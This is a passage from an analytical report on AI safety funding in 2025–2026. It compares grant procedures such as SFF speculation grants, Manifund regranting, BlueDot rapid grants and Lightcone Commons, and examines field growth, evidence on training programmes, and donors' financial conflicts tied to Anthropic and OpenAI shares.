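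Outside opinions are useful for deciding whether a grant might backfire, but this panel is not very independent of the organisations SFF funds. Four members have agreed to be named, and three of them, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received SFF money in 2025. They may be judging organisations that compete with them for the same grants. SFF normally tells recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, but only the company's staff and the funders see who gave which opinion. This secrecy lets members speak freely, but it also keeps applicants from learning that a rival objected.

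SFF withdrew one recommendation after announcing it. In October 2026 it said it had learned of public statements by the researcher John Wentworth that it found contrary to its values, and that the funders would not pay the rest of his grant. He had already received part of the money through speculation grants, SFF's faster programme.

### Speculation grants

Speculation grants are meant to fix the S-process's long delays. About 40 people, called speculators, each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give to applicants without waiting for a grant round. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators, some of whom are anonymous. Most recipients get their money within a month of approval.

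If the next round recommends a grant to an organisation that a speculator has already funded, the speculator's budget gets that money back, up to the size of the recommendation. This gives speculators a reason to predict what recommenders will like, since those who predict well can make more grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures for 2025, recommenders later endorsed $6.15 million in speculation grants, and the amount by which such grants exceeded the final recommendations was $0.59 million. The Secure AI Project, for example, got $520,000 from speculators but a recommendation of $383,000.

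Recommenders' support for organisations that speculators chose is weaker evidence of the speculators' good judgement than it looks. An application needs a speculation grant to be guaranteed a place in the round, and more than 95 percent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add others themselves but rarely do. They mostly see organisations that a speculator has already chosen, and that choice may influence them. Speculation grants were supposed to be a fast supplement to the slow process, but speculators now also control access to it.

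### Regranting and rapid grants

Manifund gives budgets to individuals who know the field, called regrantors, and lets them make the final choice of what to fund. It publishes what they do with the money. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million by 22 regrantors, an average of about $15,000 per grant. Some are much smaller, such as $502 to help someone travel from China to a conference on AI control.

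Regrantors' comments on their grants are unusually frank. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave $200,000 to Forethought, a group that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, and wrote that he had asked it to apply. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $25,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a discussion site and a conference venue. He acknowledged that this was about half his remaining budget and that he had meant to fund individuals who study whether AI systems scheme against their users.

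A regrantor doesn't need anyone else to agree, so they can act on knowledge that would be hard to put into a formal application, but they can also drift from the original purpose. Having many regrantors does not guarantee variety in what gets funded. Five of them gave Forethought a total of $365,000 in February 2026, about 18 percent of what the programme spent in a little over a year. They may all have been right about Forethought, but because the grants and comments are public, later regrantors can also follow earlier ones.

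BlueDot Impact is even faster, at least for small amounts. Applicants for its rapid grants spend about 15 minutes on the form and wait five days on average. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 of these grants, averaging just under $3,000. Its career transition grants average about $59,000 and take 12 days. Coefficient Giving closed its own career transition grant programme in September and sent applicants to BlueDot.

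A light check makes sense for a $3,000 grant. If BlueDot required the 20 hours that a Coefficient Giving investigation takes, many applicants would spend time worth a large part of the grant. The danger is that more than a thousand quick decisions add up to $3.5 million. In the second half of October BlueDot made about six rapid grants a day. It also publishes too little for outsiders to examine the results properly. Its public list had only 851 entries when its own count was 1,181.

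### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund ran from 2017 until August 2026. Its managers mostly had other jobs in AI safety and chose grants part-time, on the theory that people who ran organisations or did research would recognise good work more easily than full-time grantmakers. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), by one of them, explains that the fund closed because its managers now had more valuable things to do with their time.

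The fund also had trouble with the grants it was best placed to make. Its host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, bore the legal and reputational risks. The manager was often most enthusiastic about unusual grants, such as those to individuals, companies or groups working close to politics, but these also took the most time and created the most risk. Over the years, the manager became less willing to consider projects that would cause difficulties for the host.

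The Long-Term Future Fund was shrinking before it closed. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025. BlueDot has now made more grants, mostly in one year, than the Long-Term Future Fund ever did, though the older fund's grants averaged about $43,000. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head and accepts applications at any time. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the new fund will pay for early-stage work quickly and tolerate failure. The fund aims to answer applicants in six to eight weeks, but by November it was warning them of longer delays.

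### Lightcone Commons

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers decided to distribute most of its last $3.7 million through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a version of the S-process. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, had founded the platform. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) describes how donors who want to support the same organisation divide the cost in proportion to their budgets. If two donors with equal budgets would give a project up to $100,000 and $150,000, they split the first $100,000 equally and the second donor pays the other $50,000.

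The platform removes several of SFF's restrictions. Applicants do not need a speculation grant for full consideration, evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, and matching pledges get no automatic advantage. Donors and evaluators cannot block each other's grants, though Habryka can refuse to handle a payment through the platform's own charity or company. Selected people can make immediate grants, and the next round repays their budgets much as SFF repays speculators.

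Some of these changes reduce delay but also reduce coverage. An evaluator who reads only applications on familiar subjects will judge them better, but an application on an unfamiliar subject may get no serious reading. An SFF organiser disputed part of the comparison in the comments on Habryka's post, noting that SFF recommenders only have to skim applications and can admit ones that speculators passed over.

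Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that donors direct through them. If the first round distributes the expected $45 million, all of it goes through evaluators and nobody gets a discount, evaluators will receive $900,000 in total, or an average of $60,000 each if there are 15. Habryka estimates that a new evaluator will need at least 60 to 80 hours for a first round. Good pay may attract better people, but an evaluator earns nothing for advising a donor to wait. The evaluator with the most persuasive write-ups will earn the most, whether or not the grants turn out well.

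Habryka wants to move to monthly rounds with decisions in two to three weeks, but the first round was slower. Applications closed in late August and results were due in late October. By 1 November the platform had not published a list of grants, although at least one recipient had announced its award.

### Comparison with peer review

At a science agency, outside specialists review proposals and advise the agency's staff, who decide which to fund. The US National Science Foundation has long aimed to answer most applicants within about six months. It sends applicants the reviews without the reviewers' names and publishes a short description of each project it funds.

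| Procedure | Usual time | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | 5 days | Incomplete list of recipients |
| Manifund regranting | Sometimes days | Every grant, often with reasons |
| Coefficient Giving | 1 to 3 months; 12 days in one recent case | Most recipients and amounts |
| Lightcone Commons | About 2 months after the deadline | No results by November 2026 |
| SFF main round | 6 to 8 months | Amounts from each track |
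| National Science Foundation | About 6 months | Description of each funded project |

Private funding is not always faster than federal funding. SFF's main round takes at least as long as a typical federal grant, and only its speculation grants are quicker. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026 and planned to decide in the summer, but had announced no winners by November.

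The agency's greatest advantage is that it gives rejected scientists criticism they can use to improve their proposals. SFF asks its recommenders to give some feedback to the organisations they evaluate, but this helps only those whose applications weren't just skimmed. Manifund serves the general public better, because anyone can read why a regrantor supported a project and dispute the reasons. But regrantors usually don't explain why they passed over a project.

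### Evaluators who know the applicants

Science agencies normally bar people from reviewing proposals by close colleagues, recent co-authors and others at their institution. AI safety funders often rely on people with these ties to an applicant. As the Timaeus case showed, a regrantor may be the applicant's former mentor, and funders give the mentor a budget because of what the mentor knows.

Funders have a practical reason to let people who know an applicant judge the application. If the field has about 1,100 full-time workers, a specialised project may have only a few qualified judges, and most of them will know the applicant. Excluding them would leave the decision to people who understand the work less well. But personal knowledge helps only applicants who are already known. A talented researcher in a country with no AI safety institute can lose a grant to a weaker one in Berkeley because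 no funder has met the stronger candidate.

SFF lets people from applicant organisations serve as recommenders but limits what they can do. In past rounds, recommenders declared their conflicts of interest, and they could not discuss or fund the applicants concerned. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025 were Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI. The Main Track gave MIRI only $46,000, and almost all the rest of MIRI's SFF money came from the Freedom Track, as one would expect if both men followed such a rule. Recommenders can still help their own organisation indirectly under this rule, because when they fund other popular applicants, their fellow recommenders have more money left for it.

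Manifund relies on disclosure instead. Lauren Mangla, a regrantor, gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and said publicly that her employer was working with it on new projects. Thomas Larsen attached a conflict-of-interest note to his own $10,000 grant to the same group. Readers can take these ties into account, but only after the money has gone out. The Long-Term Future Fund dealt with Habryka's two roles by getting his platform to waive its fees. The full 5 percent fee would have been about $100,000 on a contribution of $2 million. The waiver removed the most obvious financial conflict, but managers may still have trusted the platform partly because a colleague had built it.

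Ties between funders matter too, because an applicant rejected by one funder needs another that will judge independently. *EA Funds organisational update* disclosed in 2023 that the Long-Term Future Fund's chair had joined Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the two organisations were trying to separate. Until then, someone who applied to both could have had the same person involved in each decision.

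Coefficient Giving says that many of its staff are active in, or have close personal ties to, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. It has a policy meant to keep those ties from improperly influencing decisions. However, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it had already stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with. The 2026 change makes this lack of disclosure more of a problem, because when only two people have to approve a grant, both may be friends of the applicant, and outsiders would have no way to know.

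## Whether more money produces more researchers

Money for AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people who work on it. Coefficient Giving's commitments rose by 109 percent in 2025 and should rise by at least 185 percent in 2026, while McAleese's counts of technical staff grew by 20 to 30 percent a year. More money probably produces more researchers, but slowly, because institutes have plenty of applicants and too few experienced people to supervise them. It is harder to tell how many newcomers would have entered the field without a donor's help.

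### Why headcount lags behind funding

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, describes a similar gap in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He reports that applications from would-be fellows grow by 80 percent a year and those from would-be mentors by 120 percent, but "deployed research talent" grows by only 25 percent. This agrees with McAleese's figures but may not independently confirm them, because McAleese thanks Kidd in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* for sharing data on AI safety organisations.

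Timing explains part of the gap. McAleese made his last count in September 2025, before Coefficient Giving had committed most of the new money. By his narrower definition of AI safety, the foundation's giving rose 38 percent, from about $46 million in 2023 to $63.6 million in 2024, which is not far above the growth in staff. The very large increases came later, and nobody has yet counted the people they may have brought in.

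Multi-year grants explain less of the gap than one might expect. If Coefficient Giving paid every grant in three equal annual instalments, including the $46 million in grants from 2023, its payments would still have grown from about $188 million in 2025 to $506 million in 2026, a factor of 2.7. Long grants substantially slow the growth in payments only if grants are getting longer.

Computing takes a growing share of the money. In summer 2026 MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks. For the autumn round it raised the monthly computing allowance by more than 80 percent and slightly reduced the stipend. A donor now pays about a third more per month for the same number of fellows, though the fellows can run larger experiments.

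Higher salaries don't necessarily increase the number of safety researchers. Better pay may stop good researchers from leaving for AI companies, but if a nonprofit uses the money to hire someone from another safety team, the field is no larger.

Hiring also takes time. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a series of interviews with experienced professionals and employers, one candidate describes an eight-stage, eight-month hiring process for a job managing a small team. Some organisations hire much faster. BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 people in six months of 2026 and plans to reach about 50 within a year, according to Manifund.

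Undercounting affects estimates of the field's size more than estimates of its growth. Kidd puts the field at 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs, about two to four times McAleese's total. If McAleese missed the same proportion of people in 2022 and 2025, his growth rate would still be right. But the steep rise in safety papers at conferences suggests that the part of the field he missed grew faster than the part he counted, in which case his rate is too low.

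### How many researchers $100 million can employ

For $100 million a year, a donor could support almost 1,700 doctoral students or about 100 well-paid researchers at a frontier AI company. Several of the costs below come from an early 2024 Arb Research report by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, and company pay has probably risen since. Where only a salary is available, the calculation doubles it to estimate the full cost, as McAleese did. One row instead uses Redwood Research's higher ratio of 3.3 for work that involves many experiments.

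| Type of worker | Annual cost | Source and calculation | Number for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | $60,000 | Arb Research, from US government funding | 1,670 |
| Independent researcher with a small grant | $80,000 | Arb Research, from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants | 1,250 |
| Fellow at Schmidt Sciences | $320,000 | Manifund, $160,000 doubled | 310 |
| Engineer at the company that organises SFF's grants | $600,000 | Manifund, midpoint of $250,000 to $350,000, doubled | 170 |
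| Technical employee running many experiments | $825,000 | Arb Research, midpoint of $200,000 to $300,000, times 3.3 | 120 |
| Researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic, including shares | $1 million | Arb Research, upper figure for pay alone | 100 |

The cheapest researchers depend on more expensive ones. A doctoral student needs a supervisor, whose salary is not part of the $60,000. An independent researcher on $80,000 may have no office and little computing power, so a donor could not get 1,250 productive people just by funding the second row.

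In the example with three instalments, Coefficient Giving's payments rose by $318 million between 2025 and 2026. That increase could support about 530 more people at $600,000 each, or nearly 1,000 at $320,000. If McAleese's 1,100 grew by 20 to 30 percent, the field would gain only 220 to 330 people in a year. Either the field is now growing much faster than before, or much of the new money is paying for computing, higher salaries and expansion that has not happened yet.

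### The path into the field

Many people begin with an introductory course, such as one from BlueDot Impact. Some then join a bootcamp, or a programme like AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on projects in teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. The next step is often a full-time fellowship such as MATS. People who need more time can apply for a career transition grant from BlueDot, or from Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations and offers up to $500,000.

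The fellowships are hard to enter. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120, or about 5 percent, received offers. In summer 2022 it accepted a third of its applicants. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice as many as McAleese counted in the entire field, though some people complete more than one fellowship.

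Programmes' costs vary as widely as their entry requirements. AI Safety Camp spends $60,000 to $300,000 a year, or about $600 to $3,000 for each of 100 participants. MATS spent at least $27,000 on each summer fellow in 2026, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff. Only one of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited had published its full cost per outcome.

| Programme | Reported result | Who collected the figure |
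|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | BlueDot, without defining the roles |
| Talos Fellowship | 70% of alumni (58 of 83) | Talos, for a donation appeal |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security | LASR, for recruitment posts |
| MATS | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security | MATS |
| MATS extension, 2024 | 61% full-time in AI safety within five months | MATS |
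| AI Safety Camp | 5% to 10% became researchers who otherwise would not have | Arb Research, commissioned by the camp |

The camp's result looks poor only because Arb Research tried to exclude people who would have become researchers anyway, while the other programmes count everyone who stayed. "Working in AI safety" can also mean several things. MATS reported that a third of the 36 people in its 2024 extension were doing independent research, which often depends on further grants. Only 6 percent, or about two people, had jobs at technical safety organisations, and 17 percent had found no work.

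MATS's 2025 alumni survey is even harder to interpret. In its summary, the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations is 50 to more than 80 percent, but in its table the share is at least 83 percent for every cohort and 100 percent for several. The table also lists 94 percent of the latest cohort at safety organisations and 100 percent at frontier AI companies, so the categories must overlap or contain errors. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

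### A shortage of money

People in the field disagree about whether a lack of money, grantmakers or able researchers limits its growth. Money was short for some researchers after FTX collapsed. Bergal reported in *April 2023* (2023) that applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Meanwhile, the fund raised its standards because donors had less to give. Under the new standards, it would have rejected 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022.

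Small projects still go without money. In a 2026 round run by grantmaking.ai, a new initiative under Manifund, 33 of 581 applicants received grants. Britain's AI Security Institute funded 60 of more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project, after shortlisting 101 for full proposals. Low success rates are weak evidence of a funding shortage by themselves, because many of the proposals may have been bad.

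The reviewers' opinions in the grantmaking.ai round are better evidence. They screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing from the round. At the round's average grant of $30,303, funding those 58 would have cost about $1.8 million, less than 0.2 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The field as a whole has enough money to pay for them.

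### A shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing preventing it from having more impact. In its recruitment post for grantmakers, it argues that hiring one fewer usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. It often hires fewer people than it planned, and it extended the deadline for that hiring round because too few had applied.

A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He asked why a foundation with so much money had not just given it to them. Temporary evaluators at his fund distribute millions after a month or two of work.

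Coefficient Giving's reply offered four possible reasons. An organisation may want money from other donors, or it may be able to use more money but not well enough to meet the foundation's standard. It may have received a grant too recently for staff to investigate again, or it may be waiting for staff to consider a renewal. Only the last two reasons reflect a shortage of grantmakers. A funder is still rationing money if it turns down useful work because it expects to find better uses for the money, even if it has a billion dollars to give.

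The foundation's giving rose sharply in 2026, the year it simplified its procedures, which partly supports its explanation. But it also made much larger grants, which let each grantmaker distribute more money without necessarily increasing the number of researchers.

Coefficient Giving has successfully hired grantmakers straight from university, but says it can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Research institutes have the same problem.

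### A shortage of experienced people

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. They said there were many talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. An institute can have money for ten newcomers and still hire two, because each supervisor can look after only a few before the work suffers. Institutes therefore prefer people who need little help, and rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a similar preference for people who can lead work independently.

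AI may make this worse for beginners. The employers told Teichman that they expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years because AI systems would take over routine work. They also found that experienced engineers got more out of these systems because they could recognise badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it.

The shortage extends beyond research. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) argues that people neglect operations and management jobs, although a good manager can make several researchers more productive. Yet Kidd says MATS hires only about 2 percent of applicants for its operations jobs, and that many such jobs across the field don't require deep knowledge of AI safety.

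Employers therefore cause some of the shortage themselves. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes an organisation that received 670 applications for one post, and a hiring manager who routinely found at least 20 candidates who seemed qualified to advance. Posts still stayed empty for months, partly because some employers would rather leave a job unfilled than risk a bad hire. They have some reason for caution, since one organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. But an employer who believes that dangerous AI is only a few years away should also consider the work lost when a job stays empty for eight months.

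Plenty of people are willing to mentor at MATS, which accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for its winter 2026 round. Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. That may be true, but it depends on MATS's judgement of who is strong. Kidd also argues that a shortage of founders and training programmes limits the field's growth, and he acknowledges a conflict of interest because he is a founder who runs a training programme.

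Faster growth could also lower the quality of people entering the field. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic said the typical MATS fellow had got worse as cohorts grew, and that half the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd answered that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. Someone who attended both an early and a recent cohort thought quality had fallen slightly, though the early one also had more very weak fellows. They may all be right, because a programme can select people who are better engineers but care less about the problem.

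Recruiting people into AI safety can even lead some of them to build more capable AI. Another commenter had spent years helping at workshops meant to attract safety researchers. The clearest change he saw was in a participant who had no previous interest in AI safety, decided to work on it, and a few months later joined OpenAI to make its systems more capable.

A shortage of experienced people seems to be the main limit on established institutes, while some individuals and small projects still lack money. Donors can pay for training and for senior researchers' time, but a newcomer may need years to become a good supervisor. Recruiting experienced people from other fields is quicker, but it requires employers to take more risks in hiring.

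### The missing comparison group

Training programmes choose applicants who already want to work in AI safety, so many of their graduates might have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters, a professional programme evaluator with no stake in these programmes, audited 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. The fieldbuilding organisation Kairos raised $50 million with a self-described "shallow retrospective" that covered about 80 people.

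There are signs that many participants would have persisted without help. Thirty percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. About 26 percent of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

Arb Research's study of AI Safety Camp came closest to measuring the difference a programme makes. Holton and Yagudin looked at 101 participants in three online camps and found that 21 published on AI or AI safety for the first time afterwards. They excluded those with earlier research experience, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. From this they estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants became new researchers, at a likely cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each.

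The estimate could easily be too high. Only four survey respondents said the camp had been pivotal, and if no one who skipped the survey felt the same, the share falls to 1.6 percent of 249 participants. At the camp's annual costs, each new researcher would cost between $37,500 and $187,500. Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, though Holton carried out the investigation independently.

MATS has relied on its alumni's own judgement of the programme's effect. Kidd points out that 78 percent of respondents to an earlier survey said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But "possibly" is weak evidence, and only 24 percent said MATS had sped up their publication by a month or more. Kidd says the programme mainly aims to get people into the field sooner. That can be valuable, but a researcher who arrives six months early adds only half a year of work,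 compared with possibly a whole career from someone who would otherwise never have come.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above a programme's cut-off with those just below it. Selectors can't reliably tell such similar candidates apart, so a large difference in their later careers would probably come from the programme. The main measure would be whether they worked full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Researchers could find much of this on LinkedIn. Programmes would need a legal basis for using old applications, and most would have to pool their data because each cohort is small.

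A programme's value could look very different after accounting for participants who would have entered the field without it. Suppose 80 percent of MATS's 120 summer fellows stay in the field, and 60 percent (an invented figure) of similar rejected applicants also end up there. MATS would then have added 24 people instead of 96, and its spending on stipends and computing would come to $135,000 per additional person instead of about $34,000.

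Comparing applicants near the cut-off would provide little evidence about the strongest ones. An organiser at the bootcamp provider ML4Good objected that the best three participants in a group often matter more than the other twelve combined, and are never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without a programme. Both points are reasonable, and the comparison would not settle either.

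A commenter suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing their own fellows, and that results would take 6 to 18 months when the field may have only a few years. These are serious objections to a randomised trial but not to Thomas-Walters's proposal, which uses decisions that programmes have already made. Kidd also says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail, but the foundation has not published the results. ML4Good published its own assessment after reading the audit, and says it will try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

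Even a good comparison of applicants would leave out the effect on everyone else. If a MATS graduate takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled, the programme has changed who works in the field but not how many people do. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers whom they would otherwise have hired, and those hiring for the post with 670 applicants could probably name someone.

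## Donors' own interests and their influence on research

Most of the new money that AI safety researchers hope for is in shares of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems many of these researchers study. Some earlier donors also invested in AI companies. These holdings give the donors a conflict of interest, because a study or law that makes the companies less valuable also makes the donors poorer. There is little direct evidence that donors have changed anyone's research for this reason, but much of the conflict remains despite the safeguards they have adopted.

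### The $370 billion estimate

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in her essay *The third wave of American philanthropy* that AI had created about $370 billion in new charitable assets. She added up three sources, using the companies' valuations that month. The last column updates her figures with Anthropic's closing share price on 23 November and OpenAI's June valuation of $852 billion.

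| Source | Ransohoff, May 2026 | Updated value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion (26% of $850 billion) | $192 billion (22.5% of $852 billion) |
| Anthropic's founders | $90 billion (80% of a 13% stake in a $900 billion company) | $118 billion |
| Anthropic's employees, with company matching | $60 billion | $70 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Not yet announced | $74 billion |
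| Total | $370 billion | $454 billion |

Her figure for employees was a cautious guess. She started from an estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion that assumed Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that estimate to a $900 billion valuation would give $51 billion to $103 billion.

Ransohoff then assumed that the donors would want to spend 10 percent a year, or $37 billion. She chose 10 percent because foundations pay out 5 to 9 percent of their assets on average and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 percent. If the companies doubled in value and donors spent 15 percent, she thought the annual total could approach $100 billion. Alexander Berger's forecast of about $40 billion a year uses her model, so it does not confirm her estimate.

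A reply to Ransohoff in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts 10 percent as reasonable but points out that the outcome depends on the value of two volatile companies. Possible outcomes therefore vary much more than a single figure suggests.

The $37 billion is for all causes, including global health and animal welfare. But only a twentieth of it would match the $1.85 billion that private donors expect to commit to AI safety in 2026.

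### Anthropic's share sale and pledges

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering and began trading on 19 November 2026 (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for its own offering in June but had not then decided when to list (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It now plans to list in 2027 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

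Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. They own about 1.69 billion shares, according to Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026), so the pledge is worth $112 billion at the offer price. Before the sale, they owned about a tenth of the company. That was less than Ransohoff had assumed, but the company's value had risen by two thirds since her essay.

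In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody could enforce them. The founders have not decided when to give or to whom, and they must keep some of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

The founders would also keep much of their control over the company after giving their shares away. Together they hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and each founder has a say in how those votes are used as long as they keep just 2 percent of their original shares. A separate trust limits this power because it can appoint a majority of the board. Even so, a founder could become one of the largest donors to safety research while helping to run a company that safety researchers might criticise.

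The employees' money is closer to reaching charities. About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its donation programme, in which the company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged $23 billion, to which the company would add another $53 billion. These amounts imply that longer-serving employees pledged about two thirds of the shares, so the largest gifts will probably come from people with long-standing loyalties to Anthropic.

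Anthropic staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). Many cannot sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027, as Pollard explains in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Money they give through donor-advised funds may take much longer to reach a research institute, because these funds have no annual payout requirement.

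The Public Benefit Fund is different because Anthropic owns it outright. Anthropic gave the fund 5 percent of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic has not said how it will govern the fund or when the fund will start giving. If the fund paid for outside tests of Anthropic's models, the testers would be taking money from the company whose models they were testing, and a higher share price could make the fund larger.

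Companies also pay outsiders directly. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In August OpenAI announced grants for 14 independent projects to test, challenge and build on its policy proposals, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*. The invitation to challenge the company is welcome, but OpenAI chose which projects to fund.

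### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that formally controls OpenAI, is the largest part of Ransohoff's estimate. At the end of 2025, it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025.

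When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its foundation committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience but didn't say how quickly it would spend the money. It later promised at least $1 billion for 2026. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on *The New York Times*.

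At that pace the foundation commits about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of its holdings. Ransohoff's model assumes $22 billion a year. Substituting the actual pace reduces her total from $37 billion a year to about $16.5 billion. The foundation may speed up as it hires staff and once OpenAI lists its shares, but most of the expected boom has yet to appear in its grants.

Safety is one of several causes the OpenAI Foundation supports. Its AI resilience programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the programme, was one of the few OpenAI co-founders still at the company when he took the job, according to the Associated Press (2026). By 1 November the foundation had not listed the more than $130 million in resilience grants that it was finalising in June, and Manifund could find no way for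 safety researchers to apply.

The OpenAI Foundation has been much more open about its other grants than about those for AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), written by two members of its staff, describes examples from more than $125 million in grants for scientific data. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 nonprofits that share $50 million for local services, arts and journalism. The foundation has not yet named the AI safety researchers it funds, perhaps only because its resilience team is small and the grants are unfinished. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the money supports work that is critical of OpenAI.

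The foundation has a stronger financial conflict than any other funder in the field because nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI. A safety finding that lowered the company's value by a tenth of 1 percent would cost the foundation $167 million, more than the minimum it had announced for the resilience grants. Its charitable purpose requires it to put the public first, and its safety committee can stop a release. But when the restructuring took effect, almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

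The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that other nonprofits worried early on about the OpenAI Foundation's independence and accountability. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He is well qualified to judge safety grants and has worked outside the company, but he is only one director, and his appointment does not reduce the foundation's dependence on OpenAI's share price.

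### Tallinn, Moskovitz and the 2017 grant

Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. Four of the major funders in Manifund's bulletin are therefore former investors in Anthropic or depend on people who were. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses invested another $500 million in Anthropic, while his Future Fund was paying for safety research.

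These investors had a respectable reason to buy shares in Anthropic. Its founders had left OpenAI promising to take more care, and an investor who cared about safety might want the company to succeed. But the field is divided over whether a safety-minded company makes AI development safer or simply speeds up the race, and the shares gave these investors a financial stake in one answer.

A donor's personal ties can matter as much as its shareholdings. When Open Philanthropy explained its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and would join OpenAI's board.

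Open Philanthropy's disclosure was specific, but it did not remove the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy needed expert advice on whether to fund OpenAI, and two of the experts it normally relied on worked there. An adviser with no connection to OpenAI would have found it easier to recommend against the grant or ask for stricter conditions.

These relationships became more important as the people involved rose to senior positions. Dario and Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, joined the company in 2025 after leaving Open Philanthropy. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Jacob Trefethen also moved from Coefficient Giving to the OpenAI Foundation, where he leads its life sciences grants. Some of this overlap is unavoidable in a field that had only a few dozen people in 2015, but it means that a researcher who offends one funder may also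 offend friends of another.

### Which conflicts the safeguards remove

Tallinn leaves grant recommendations to the evaluators of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), so it is hard for him to turn down a critic of Anthropic without anyone noticing. But he still decides how much of his money each evaluator directs, and he can refuse to pay a grant they recommend. Evaluators who want to keep their influence therefore have a reason to consider his preferences.

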